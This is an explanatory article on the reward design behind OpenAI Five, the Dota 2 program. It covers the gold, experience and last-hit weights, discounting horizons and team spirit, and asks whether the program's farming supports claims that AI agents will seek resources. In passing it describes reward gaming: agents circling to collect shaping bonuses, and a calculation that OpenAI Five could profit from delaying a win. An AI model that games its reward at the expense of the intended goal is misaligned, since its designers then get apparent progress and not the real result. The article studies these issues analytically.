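# OpenAI Five's rewards for gold, experience and last hits in Dota 2, and what its play shows about resource-seeking

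## What was OpenAI Five, and what is disputed about it?

OpenAI Five was a program that the AI company OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the main technical account of the project, describes this as the first time an AI system defeated the world champions of an esport. People cite the program in arguments about whether capable machines will seek resources, because it gathered gold and experience in game after game. How much it can add to those arguments depends on how OpenAI trained it.

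### The game

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five players compete on a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. In the ordinary game, players choose from more than a hundred heroes. The teams' bases are in opposite corners, and each contains a building called the Ancient. A team wins only by destroying the other's Ancient, which typically takes about 45 minutes, so it can collect more gold than its opponents and still lose.

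Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases. Both sides send a steady stream of creeps down each lane. These are small soldiers that no player controls, and they walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever opposes them. Towers guard the lanes in tiers and shoot at enemies within range. A team must destroy them from the outermost inwards before it can attack the Ancient. Each team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, and fog hides the rest.

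Heroes start weak and grow stronger by gaining experience and gold. A hero gains experience by being nearby when enemy units die, which raises its level and strengthens its abilities. Gold buys items, from healing potions (The Register, 2018) to expensive equipment that makes a hero hit harder or survive longer. Creeps are the steadiest source of gold, but a creep's gold goes to the hero that lands the killing blow, called the last hit. Last hits take practice because friendly creeps attack the same target and often kill it first. A player can also deny a creep, which means killing one on their own side when it is nearly dead, so that the opponent gets no gold and less experience for it.

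Killing creeps for gold and experience is called farming. Some farming happens away from the lanes, where there are neutral creeps that belong to neither team. Players also earn gold by destroying towers and killing enemy heroes, and killing a rich hero earns more than killing a poor one. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, this makes repeatedly killing the same weak hero a poor way to get ahead.

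Gold on the map is limited at any moment, so a human team has to decide who gets it. Some heroes, called cores, become powerful once they own expensive items. Support heroes can be useful with very little gold. They protect the cores early in the game and usually leave the last hits to them. When OpenAI (2018) announced the system in June of that year, it noted that OpenAI Five tended to give support heroes a lot of early gold and experience, unlike human players at the time.

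A hero that dies has to wait before it returns, and the wait tends to grow as the game goes on. The player can skip the wait by paying gold, which is called buyback. According to the gaming site Player.One, OpenAI Five suffered early losses in the first game against OG, then turned the game around by buying heroes back immediately. Gold in Dota 2 therefore buys damage, survival and time on the map. A team trying only to destroy the enemy Ancient still has good reason to collect gold, which is a large part of why the program's behaviour is hard to interpret.

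### Reward and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program being trained) takes an action, its surroundings change, and the training system gives it a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to raise the total reward it collects over time, with later rewards usually counting less than earlier ones.

OpenAI Five chose its actions using a neural network, a mathematical function with about 159 million adjustable numbers. The network took in a description of the game and returned a probability for each action a hero could take. The numbers were random at first. As data from new games came in, a learning algorithm adjusted them slightly, making actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected and less likely if they had led to less.

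The reward is a number in the training code, whereas gold is a quantity inside the game that a hero can hold, spend or partly lose by dying. Berner and colleagues' published list of the network's inputs includes the current gold of a hero and its teammates, but not the reward. The reward stops when training stops, and the network goes on playing as training left it.

The people who set up the training choose the reward. A win-only reward, the obvious choice for a game, depends only on the final result. OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions in a game, compared with perhaps 80 moves in a game of chess, so the final result gives very little information about which decisions mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A shaped reward eases it by also rewarding intermediate results, which gives the agent a signal within seconds or minutes of doing something useful.

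OpenAI used a shaped reward, which rewarded gold, experience and other gains as well as victory. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this differed from their goal, which was to maximise the chance of beating professional players. The team drew up the reward at the start from its own familiarity with the game, so it contained human opinions about how to play well. If an agent trained only on winning learns to farm, the most likely explanation is that farming helped it win, but an agent trained on a shaped reward may have learned to farm because farming was itself rewarded.

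OpenAI trained the agent through self-play, meaning that it practised against itself. The latest version of the network played against itself in 80% of training games and against an older version in the other 20%. The older versions were meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor but forgets how to play against other opponents. Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. In the first games, OpenAI reports, the heroes on both sides walked aimlessly around the map. By the time of its match with OG, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to OpenAI (2019).

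### The system

Five copies of a single network, with identical parameters, each controlled one hero. Each copy had its own running memory and an input marking which hero it controlled. The copies received nearly the same information because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see. To share the few inputs that differed between heroes, the network pooled a quarter of each copy's processed input across all five. The network chose an action on every fourth frame, or seven and a half times a second. Its input was about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game, rather than the screen image.

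OpenAI simplified the game in two ways. The program could play only 17 heroes, and matches against it used only those heroes. OpenAI also left out a few items that let a player control several units at once.

Hand-written rules controlled some of OpenAI Five's play. They fixed which items each hero bought and in what order, and the order in which heroes improved their abilities. They also chose which items a hero kept ready for use and steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop. The network therefore learned how to get gold but had little control over how it was spent. One exception was buyback, which spends gold to revive a dead hero immediately. OpenAI moved that decision from a script to the network in December 2018.

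OpenAI chose to start OpenAI Five from random parameters rather than train it to imitate people, although it had plenty of human games to use. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), a post about an earlier program that played one against one, the team reported that it had downloaded 5.8 million expert games and named imitation as one well-established starting point for the five-a-side game. Berner and colleagues acknowledge one small use of human records. During training they varied the scripted shopping lists at random, drawing the substitutes from the items people usually buy for each hero. Human knowledge had much more influence through the scripts and the reward.

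The training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and included about 180 days of actual training. During the run, OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, added items and actions, and moved to new versions of Dota 2 as Valve released them, each time carrying over the learned parameters rather than starting again. The name "OpenAI Five" also covers earlier versions. The June 2018 announcement describes a smaller network that predates this run, so its remarks on playing style do not necessarily apply to the program that beat OG.

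### The record

OpenAI's one-against-one program beat several leading professionals in August 2017. The five-hero system, OpenAI Five, had more mixed results in its first year. On 5 August 2018 it won a best-of-three match against a strong team, four of whose members had played professionally, but lost the third game after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. *The International 2018* (OpenAI, 2018) reports that its opponents were the professional team paiN Gaming and a side of Chinese star players, and that it kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

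OpenAI Five did not lose another of the major matches that Berner and colleagues list. Between October 2018 and February 2019 it won all ten games it played against three professional teams, and in April 2019 it beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins, and people often quit when they expected to lose, sometimes before play had properly begun. These games make up 3,140 of the 7,215 victories, but excluding them only lowers the win rate to 99.0%. The public games kept the 17-hero limit, so they did not test the program on the full version of Dota 2.

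Matches against people were too rare to guide training, so OpenAI also measured its agents automatically with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to chess's Elo. The agent under test plays a pool of reference agents with fixed ratings, and its rating changes with the results. In the five-a-side tests, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0. An agent rated about 8.3 points above another wins roughly 80% of their games, and one rated 10 points above wins about 85%. A bot that OpenAI wrote by hand, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, is rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG is rated 254.

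These ratings cannot be compared with those from OpenAI's one-against-one experiments, which used a different scale on which 70 already meant semi-professional play. TrueSkill is also based only on who wins, so two agents with the same rating may collect very different amounts of gold.

### The dispute

The disagreement is over what programs like OpenAI Five show about machines in general. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, advanced AI agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including resources. Critics commonly reply that people hoard because hoarding helped their ancestors survive, and that a machine without that history would have no such urge. Game-playing agents seem to counter this reply, because they have no evolved drives and start from random numbers, yet still learn to gather resources. This suggests that intelligence applied to a goal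 is enough. OpenAI Five is a doubtful example because OpenAI rewarded it during training for gaining gold and experience, whether or not its team went on to win. Those rewards could have given the program the kind of urge that critics say evolution gave people. Berner and colleagues themselves remark that its style of play "is likely influenced by our shaped reward function". But the rewards do not prove the critics right, because gold helps to win games of Dota 2, and an agent rewarded only for winning might have learned to collect it too.

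## What exactly did the reward pay for?

The usual summary of OpenAI Five's reward comes from OpenAI's June 2018 announcement, which described it as mostly the figures that human players watch to judge how they are doing: net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits. The full list of weights, which Berner and colleagues published later, matches that summary only on deaths. It has no entry for net worth or assists, and its entries for kills and last hits are negative. A hero lost 0.6 for killing an enemy but still came out ahead, because the kill also brought gold and experience, which were rewarded separately.

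The table compares the final weights with those in OpenAI's 2018 notes on the reward. It omits one entry, a penalty during training for heroes that strayed from their assigned lanes. A dash marks an entry missing from the 2018 notes.

| Kind | Entry | Final weight | Goes to | 2018 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | hero | 0.006 |
| | Gold spent on items without the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | hero | – |
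| | Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | hero | 0.002 |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | hero | +0.16 |
| | Deny | 0.15 | hero | 0.2 |
| Fighting | Own death | −1 | hero | −1 |
| | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | hero | −0.6 |
| | Health, empty to full | 2 | hero | 2 |
| | Mana, empty to full | 0.75 | hero | 0.75 |
| | Death of the team's courier | −2 | team | – |
| | Gaining the Aegis | 5 | team | – |
| Structures | Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | team | 2.25 |
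| | Tier 2 tower | 3 | team | 3 |
| | Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | team | 4.5 |
| | Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | team | 2.25 |
| | Shrine | 2.25 | team | 2.25 |
| | Barracks | 6 | team | 6 |
| | Destroying the last enemy barracks | 4 | team | 4 |
| | Enemy Ancient's health, full to empty | 5 | team | 5 |
| Victory | Winning | 5 | team | 5, in two halves |

The size of each reward relative to the others mattered, but its absolute size meant little because the training code rescaled rewards by a running estimate of their spread.

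For that comparison, the column showing who receives the reward matters as much as the weight. A solo entry goes only to the hero involved. A team entry goes in full to all five heroes, so it is in effect five times as large as a solo entry with the same weight. For example, a tier 1 tower brings 2.25 to each hero and 11.25 to the team, while a hero that collects 375 gold gets 2.25 and its teammates get nothing.

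### Gold and experience

A hero earned a reward of 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained, so 1,000 gold earned it 6. The hero kept that reward even if it later spent the gold or died and lost some of it.

The entry therefore rewarded income rather than wealth. If two heroes collected the same gold at the same moments, they got the same reward for it, even if one spent it all and the other spent none. "Net worth" describes this poorly, since a hero's net worth falls when it loses gold and the reward did not. OpenAI Five had a direct incentive to bring gold in but no direct incentive to keep it, which matters for any claim about hoarding.

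Heroes also received a small reward for spending gold, a tenth of the rate for earning it, provided they did not use the courier. Scripts decided what to buy, so the network probably influenced this reward through whether a hero went to a shop in person.

The reward per unit of experience was a third of that for gold, but experience was easier to get because it did not require landing the last hit.

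Berner and colleagues based the reward scheme loosely on potential-based shaping, a way of adding extra reward that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but they note that this guarantee does not cover their version.

### What a last hit was worth

The entry for last hits has opposite signs in the two published versions of the reward. Berner and colleagues list it as −0.16 and explain that the gold and experience are already worth a great deal, so the deduction lowers the total for a last hit to about 0.4. The 2018 notes list it as +0.16, describe it as a supplement to the gold and experience, and identify the entry for killing heroes as the negative one. Each value is consistent with the explanation given for it, and Berner and colleagues do not comment on the change of sign.

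Creep values from the game allow a rough check on the total of 0.4. OpenAI Five played OG on version 7.21d. In the previous major version, according to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Version 7.20*, denying a melee creep (the ordinary close-combat kind) gave 20% of its bounty, or 7 to 8 gold, which implies a full bounty of 35 to 40. Valve then lowered the average bounty by 3, according to its *Product Update* (2019), leaving about 35.

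The figure for experience is less certain. An undated guide on the gaming site Blix.gg gives 57 for a melee creep, along with the same 35 gold. The general changes in 7.21, which SteamDB reproduces, include none to the experience from lane creeps, but that does not confirm the 57. If one hero collects all the experience, a last hit on a melee creep comes to:

0.006 × 35 + 0.002 × 57 − 0.16 = 0.21 + 0.114 − 0.16 ≈ 0.16

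This is less than half of the published total, and the creep would have to give about 74 gold to reach 0.4. A ranged creep is worth 0.32, using Blix.gg's figures of 50 gold and 90 experience. Siege creeps appear much less often and are worth about 0.41, based on the 59 to 72 gold and 88 experience listed on a current page of the Dota 2 Wiki. The published 0.4 therefore fits the most valuable lane creep and overstates the most common one. Changing the sign does not fix this, because a melee creep would then be worth 0.48.

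The sign of the last-hit weight makes a bigger difference to the reward for the killing blow itself. A nearby hero gets the experience either way, so landing the blow adds only the gold and last-hit rewards. For a melee creep, these total 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05 with the final weights, and would total 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37 if the last-hit weight were positive.

Denying, or landing the killing blow on a creep from one's own side, gave a hero a reward of 0.15, plus about 0.04 for the gold. With the final weights, this total of 0.19 was nearly four times the immediate reward for last-hitting an enemy creep. If the weight on last hits were positive, the last hit would bring a larger reward than the deny. NAVI's *Patch 7.21c focused on small balance changes* reports that a deny also cut the opponents' experience from that creep to 35% of the usual amount. The agent didn't necessarily prefer denying, since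 the gold from a last hit buys items that bring in more reward later. But the immediate reward for a last hit was much smaller than the gold weight alone suggests.

### Fighting

Similarly, the −0.6 for killing a hero reduces a large reward without cancelling it. Under the 7.20 rules, the killers share 40 experience plus 14% of the experience the victim had gathered. The gold depends on the victim's level. The Dota 2 Wiki's notes on a later update give the older formula as 99 + 7.2 × level, though version 7.21 may not have used exactly this formula. On these figures, a hero that kills a level 5 opponent with 2,000 experience, unaided, gets 0.81 for the gold and 0.64 for the experience, which leaves 0.85 after the deduction. Killing a level 1 opponent with no experience leaves only about 0.12.

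Dying reduced a hero's reward by 1, in addition to the penalty for the health it had lost. OpenAI gave a hero with a fraction x of its full health a score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2, and the reward was twice the change in that score. Falling from full health to three-quarters reduced the reward by about 0.25, while losing the last quarter reduced it by about 0.93. Healing earned back the reward lost to damage, whereas the reward for gold counted only gains.

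The reward also rose and fell with mana, the energy that heroes spend on spells. A spell that used a third of a hero's mana lowered the hero's reward by 0.25, and the hero regained this as its mana returned.

Two of the fighting entries applied to the whole team. Each hero lost 2 when the team lost its courier, twice the penalty for its own death. Each hero gained 5 when the team got the Aegis, the same as for winning the game. The Aegis is an item that revives its holder once, and teams get it by killing Roshan, a powerful neutral creature. The system OpenAI announced in June 2018 did not yet play with Roshan.

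### Buildings and victory

For most buildings, OpenAI gave two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building lost health and the remaining third when it fell. A tier 1 tower was worth 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for its destruction. The deeper towers were worth more, up to 4.5 for the tier 3 towers that protect the barracks. Barracks were worth 6. Destroying them strengthens the attacking side's creeps, and a team that destroyed the last enemy barracks got another 4.

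Towers also give gold when they fall, so a team was rewarded twice for destroying one, for the tower and for the gold. OpenAI deducted some reward for kills and, in the final list, for last hits to offset the gold they give, but the list has no such deduction for towers.

OpenAI Five received a reward of 5 for reducing the enemy Ancient from full health to zero and another 5 for the victory that followed. The 2018 notes give the same total of 10, but split it into 5 for the Ancient's health, 2.5 for its destruction and 2.5 as a bonus for winning.

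### Three adjustments to the total

Before using these sums, the training code subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. OpenAI said this was to stop the agents from finding situations that benefited both teams. In self-play the same network usually controls both sides, so two teams might otherwise do well by leaving each other alone and farming.

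Because of the subtraction, a team gains reward from gold only by gathering it faster than the other team. The subtraction also turns every loss for one side into a gain for the other. When a hero dies, its −1 adds 0.2 to the reward of each of its five opponents. An agent therefore gained from hurting enemy heroes and defending its own towers, although the list has no entry for either.

The next adjustment reduced rewards as the game went on. Heroes become much stronger over time, so the late game produces far more gold, kills and damage than the early game, and the OpenAI team found that training would otherwise concentrate on the late stages. It therefore multiplied rewards by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the start. A reward of 1 at the start shrinks to 0.6 after ten minutes, 0.22 after thirty and 0.1 after forty-five. Berner and colleagues exempt the reward for winning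 from this, but the 2018 notes apply it to all rewards.

OpenAI then shared rewards among teammates according to the setting it called team spirit, written τ (tau). At 0, each hero kept its own reward, and at 1, all five received the team average. In between, each hero received a mixture:

(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

The three adjustments fit into one formula, which covers everything except the reward for winning:

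final reward = 0.6^(T/10) × [(1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average − enemy average]

The melee creep from the earlier example is worth 0.164 to the hero that kills it. If the kill comes ten minutes into the game, the time factor reduces this to 0.098. With team spirit at 0.3, the killer receives about 0.075 and each teammate about 0.006. With team spirit at 1, all five receive about 0.02. Each enemy hero loses about 0.02 in either case.

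OpenAI wanted heroes to act for the team, so it aimed for a team spirit of 1, at which each hero receives a fifth of everything its team earns. Sharing rewards this way makes it hard for a hero to learn which ones its own actions caused, so OpenAI raised the setting gradually, from 0.3 to 1.0 over the main training run. The range for the earlier system was 0.2 to 0.97, according to the 2018 notes.

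Small-scale tests supported starting with low team spirit. Agents learned fastest with team spirit at 0 until they reached a TrueSkill rating of about 125, well above that of OpenAI's hand-written bot. By ratings of 150 and 175, 0.5 gave the greatest speed-up. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but these tests covered only about the first week.

Setting team spirit below 1 may have caused a problem with one item, Divine Rapier. This valuable weapon drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. In Rerun, a second training run from scratch in 2019, agents got worse once they began using the weapon, and they continued to improve when OpenAI banned it. The original run did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suggest that this was because OpenAI had added the item only after team spirit reached 1. They hypothesize that the weapon's changes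 of ownership made rewards harder to predict.

### What had no entry

Several things that matter in Dota 2 brought no reward of their own. The network could place wards, small fixed devices that reveal the area around them, but it earned no reward for doing so. It also earned no reward for holding an area of the map, apart from any gold, experience and buildings the team gained there.

The list also has no entry for giving up resources to a teammate. When team spirit was low, a hero that left a last hit to a stronger ally gave up most of the reward. When team spirit was 1, the immediate reward was the same whichever of them took the last hit, so any advantage in leaving it to the stronger hero had to come from what that hero did with the gold later.

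The reward had no entry for buyback either. Because spending gold did not reduce the reward, reviving a hero this way carried no direct penalty, even at a bad moment. The network had to learn the timing from what happened afterwards.

If the reward had no entry for a behaviour, the agent may still have had help finding it. The reward covered kills and barracks. Wards can lead to kills, and a well-timed buyback can save a barracks. But the network had to learn the link between those actions and the reward.

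### Who set the weights

The OpenAI team set the reward weights from its own knowledge of Dota 2. It made only minor changes to them when new versions of the game came out, and left these out of its log of major changes to the system. It never adjusted the health curve. Berner and colleagues report that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well", and say that they could not test every detail of the training system separately. They ran a small experiment with all the intermediate rewards switched off, but report none that varied only the weight for gold or only the weight for experience.

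The agents' reward did not always match the one OpenAI intended. In June 2018, the company disclosed that a bug in the code behind its victories over amateur teams had given heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

A later accident showed that the shaped reward could fail to reflect an improvement in play. While debugging the network, a team member set 128 of its learned numbers to zero. These numbers were left over from an early experiment with team spirit. The altered network won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement.

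## How much was gold worth compared with winning?

By the weights alone, winning mattered far more than gold. With team spirit at 1, each hero gets 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, because the training code subtracts the enemy average. Winning rather than losing is therefore worth 10. A unit of gold collected at minute 5 is worth about 0.0009 to each hero, because the time factor has cut its weight from 0.006 to 0.0046 and the five heroes share it. At that rate, a team would have to collect about 10,800 gold to match the difference between winning and losing.

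But a win comes only at the end of the game, and training gave rewards less weight the further away they were. Early in OpenAI Five's training, this discount was so steep that, at minute 5 of a game, winning counted for much less than killing a single creep.

### Discounting and the horizon

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn to maximise a discounted sum of rewards instead of a plain one:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

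Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. Discounting makes learning easier because later rewards are affected by more events unrelated to the action the agent is learning about. But it also gives the agent little incentive to prepare for anything far off.

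OpenAI Five acted seven and a half times a second, so its discount factors were all very close to 1 and are hard to compare by eye. Berner and colleagues convert them into a stretch of game time, which they call the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about 180 seconds. The formula comes from adding up the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so a steady stream of reward that goes on forever is worth as much as H seconds of it without discounting. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less the further away they are. A reward one horizon away keeps 37% of its value, and one five horizons away keeps less than 1%.

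In the main training run, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 14 minutes. Rerun, the second run from scratch, started at three minutes and moved to six after about 20 days. For its earlier system of June 2018, OpenAI reported the half-life, the time it takes a reward to lose half its weight. The half-life rose from 46 seconds to five minutes, equivalent to horizons of roughly 67 seconds and seven and a half minutes.

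Those horizons were long by the standards of the field. OpenAI compared them with half-lives of 0.5 seconds, the longest in the paper that introduced its learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, a system for Atari games. OpenAI's researchers had expected horizons of several minutes to require fundamentally new methods. A 14-minute horizon still covers less than a third of an ordinary game of Dota 2.

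### Longer horizons won more games

Berner and colleagues tested different horizons on an agent that was already skilled, because they did not expect an agent learning from scratch to plan far ahead. They had trained it with a horizon of 180 seconds. They then continued training separate copies of it with different horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison, and measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, about 6 to 12 minutes, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

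OpenAI's researchers concluded that their training method could connect actions to rewards 6 to 12 minutes later. It is less clear which rewards were responsible for the result, because a longer horizon increases the weight of victory, of a tower that will fall in five minutes and of the gold that a new item will help collect, all at the same time.

Rerun's results give some reason to doubt that the extra weight on victory was the main reason for OpenAI Five's strength. Rerun's time horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had trained with a horizon of 840 seconds. Berner and colleagues list the move from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that were "ultimately not important".

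### An exchange rate between gold and victory

The figures below show how much gold a victory was worth to the agent at a given moment. They are calculated from the published weights and horizons, and OpenAI did not report them. They assume a team spirit of 1 and count only the reward for winning.

At minute 5 of a game that will end at minute 30, the result is 1,500 seconds away. An agent with a horizon of 180 seconds discounts it to e^(−1500/180), or 0.00024, of its full value, so the difference of 10 in reward between winning and losing shrinks to 0.0024. Each hero gets a reward of 0.00093 for a unit of gold at minute 5, so that difference is worth 2.6 gold. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the difference shrinks only to 1.68, which is worth about 1,800 gold.

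Repeating the sum for other moments in the same 30-minute game gives the gold, collected by the whole team, that would match the difference between winning and losing:

| Horizon | At minute 5 | At minute 15 | At minute 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | under 0.000001 | 0.005 | 200 |
| 180 seconds | 3 | 120 | 5,600 |
| 360 seconds | 170 | 1,500 | 13,000 |
| 840 seconds | 1,800 | 6,100 | 21,000 |

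Killing an ordinary melee creep earned a hero a reward of 0.164, before the adjustments for time and team spirit. At minute 5, with a 180-second horizon, one such kill brought about ten times as much reward as the whole difference between winning and losing. With a 360-second horizon, a team needed about six kills to match that difference, and with an 840-second horizon it needed about 66, or 13 for each hero.

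Lower team spirit makes gold worth even more relative to winning, because a hero keeps more of the reward for the gold it collects. Rerun began with a team spirit of 0.3 and a horizon of 180 seconds. At minute 5, under those settings, collecting 0.7 gold was worth as much to a hero as winning the game. Rerun finished with a team spirit of 0.8 and a horizon of 360 seconds, which raised the amount to about 93 gold. Counting the reward for destroying the Ancient as part of winning raises all these amounts by about a fifth.

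An agent with a horizon of three minutes or less had ample reason to farm at minute 5, whether or not farming helped it win. The rewards for gold and experience are enough to explain the behaviour, and the reward for winning was too small at that point to add anything noticeable. The reward for winning did matter towards the end of the game, even under short horizons, so these agents still had a reason to finish once victory was within reach.

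The reward for winning mattered much in the early game only under the longest horizons, and even then most of the incentive to collect gold came from the gold reward itself. At minute 5, with a horizon of 840 seconds, 1,000 gold earned each hero a direct reward of 0.93. To be worth as much through winning, that gold would have had to raise the chance of victory by 55 percentage points, which is hard to believe when a team of five can gather 1,000 gold from about 30 creeps. At minute 25 the same calculation gives about 5 points, which is much more plausible. An agent with a long horizon may well have gathered gold late in the game largely because gold helps to win, but its farming in the first few minutes is poor evidence of that.

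The exchange rate leaves out the effect of spending gold. Better items help a hero get more gold, kills and towers in the following minutes, and these were also rewarded. This strengthens the incentive to collect gold at every time horizon, but doesn't make that incentive any more dependent on winning.

### Shaping that leaves the best strategy alone

It is possible to reward intermediate progress without distorting the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. They studied Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In this model an agent moves between states by taking actions, and what happens next depends only on the current state and the action it takes. Extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if they have the form

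F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step and s′ is the state after it. Φ (phi) is called the potential, and it can be any function that gives each state a number. The authors also showed that no other kind of extra reward is safe in general. For any other form, the extra rewards may make an inferior strategy the best one, unless one knows more about the particular problem.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on this result, gives the example of a bicycle that must pass through a row of positions to reach a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth forever collects more than one that reaches the goal.

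Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in a 1998 paper that Klassen quotes. They rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot soccer player rewarded for reaching the ball, since it can earn more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

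Potentials remove the reward for going in circles. Klassen gives the bicycle's positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now incurs an extra penalty of 3, so the two cancel out over a round trip.

The same cancellation works for any sequence of states. Suppose an agent takes three steps, passing through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. With discounting, its bonuses add up to:

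(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials of the states in between each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the third step ends the game and the designer gives finished games a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started.

For gold, a potential could be 0.006 times a hero's net worth. Without discounting, a hero that starts with nothing and collects 500 gold raises its potential from 0 to 3 and earns a bonus of 3. If it then dies and loses 100 gold, it gets a penalty of 0.6. When the game ends, the remaining potential disappears, for a penalty of 2.4. The total is 0, the same as for a hero that never collected any gold. The hero still gets an immediate signal that gold is useful, but only winning can make one whole strategy better than another.

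OpenAI's reward scheme would give that hero 3 for the gold and take none of it back, which is the main reason the guarantee does not cover the scheme. Rewarding income would not be a problem in itself if the training code deducted the total at the end of each game, because the gold a hero has earned so far could serve as a potential. The health reward came closer to the proper form because healing restored the reward lost to damage. But it left out the γ in the formula, and the time factor made the penalty for an injury at minute 10 larger than the reward for healing the same amount at minute 20.

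The theorem also assumes a simpler setting than Dota 2. Ng and colleagues proved it for a single agent in a Markov decision process, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out. Dota 2 has ten players, and in self-play all of them change as training goes on.

The gold reward could make it the best strategy for a team to postpone a win it could have at once, if it is collecting gold much faster than its opponents. At minute 25, with a horizon of 840 seconds, delaying the win by one minute lowers each hero's discounted reward by about 0.5, counting the rewards for the victory and for the Ancient. The gold reward makes up this loss if the team gathers 1,500 more gold than its opponents during that minute. With a horizon of 180 seconds, the team would need to outgain them by more than three times as much, because a shorter horizon discounts the delayed rewards more heavily.

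Under the published rewards, OpenAI Five could therefore get more reward by dragging out a one-sided game, at least if the delay did not put the win at risk. It won its second game against OG in 21 minutes, which does not suggest that it had learned to do this.

The mathematics also helps explain why agents with short horizons played so well. Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the value of a state, meaning the total reward the best strategy would collect from there on. If the match were exact, the agent could look just one step ahead and still play perfectly, because the potential would already reflect every later consequence of its action. OpenAI's weights worked somewhat like a rough version of such a potential. A tower or a thousand gold stood in for a better chance of winning that the agent's horizon was too short to capture.

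OpenAI had something closer to the ideal potential, which was an estimate of the probability of winning. A small component added to the network computed this estimate from the network's memory, and OpenAI used it to choose heroes and analyse games. The published reward does not include the estimate.

### When the reward and winning came apart

The clearest sign of error in the shaped reward as a stand-in for winning is that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero improved the agent.

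In the team-spirit experiment that produced those parameters, OpenAI picked one of four values at random for each training game and gave the network a learned code of 128 numbers for that value. OpenAI soon abandoned the experiment, but it could not easily remove parts of the network with its tools, so one of the codes stayed as a constant input. Berner and colleagues show that this input adds nothing to what the network can compute, since adjusting other parameters would have the same effect. They also tried moving the 128 numbers in other random directions, which made the agent worse every time, and they do not know why zero was special.

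The improvement was small. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a little over one point of TrueSkill, and OpenAI's small-scale training runs differed by about two points even with identical settings.

The weights may explain why the shaped reward did not noticeably rise along with the win rate. Winning 55% of games instead of 50% is worth 0.5 to each hero before discounting. At minute 5, the gold from about 15 melee creeps is worth the same to the team. An agent that won slightly more often but collected slightly less gold could therefore have the same total reward, in which case training would not favor it.

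The bug that punished heroes for reaching level 25, then the game's highest level, seems to be evidence for the opposite view, because the agents played well despite it. The version of 6 June won every game it played against a team of OpenAI employees, a team of Valve employees and a group of strong players from the audience. OpenAI Five also won two of its first three games against each of two teams whose members trained together, an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional team at the 99th.

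An agent beat good players despite a serious mistake in its reward. This looks like evidence against the common worry that heavy optimisation will turn even a small mistake in the reward into badly wrong behaviour.

But this mistake probably had little effect on the agent's choices during most of a game. The four games that Berner and colleagues list for 6 June lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, and heroes usually reach level 25 later than that. Discounting would also have made the penalty count for little during most of a longer game. OpenAI did not publish its size, but suppose it was 100, a hundred times the penalty for dying. For an agent at minute 5, with the longest horizon OpenAI was then using, a penalty of 100 at minute 40 would have counted for about as much as 25 gold.

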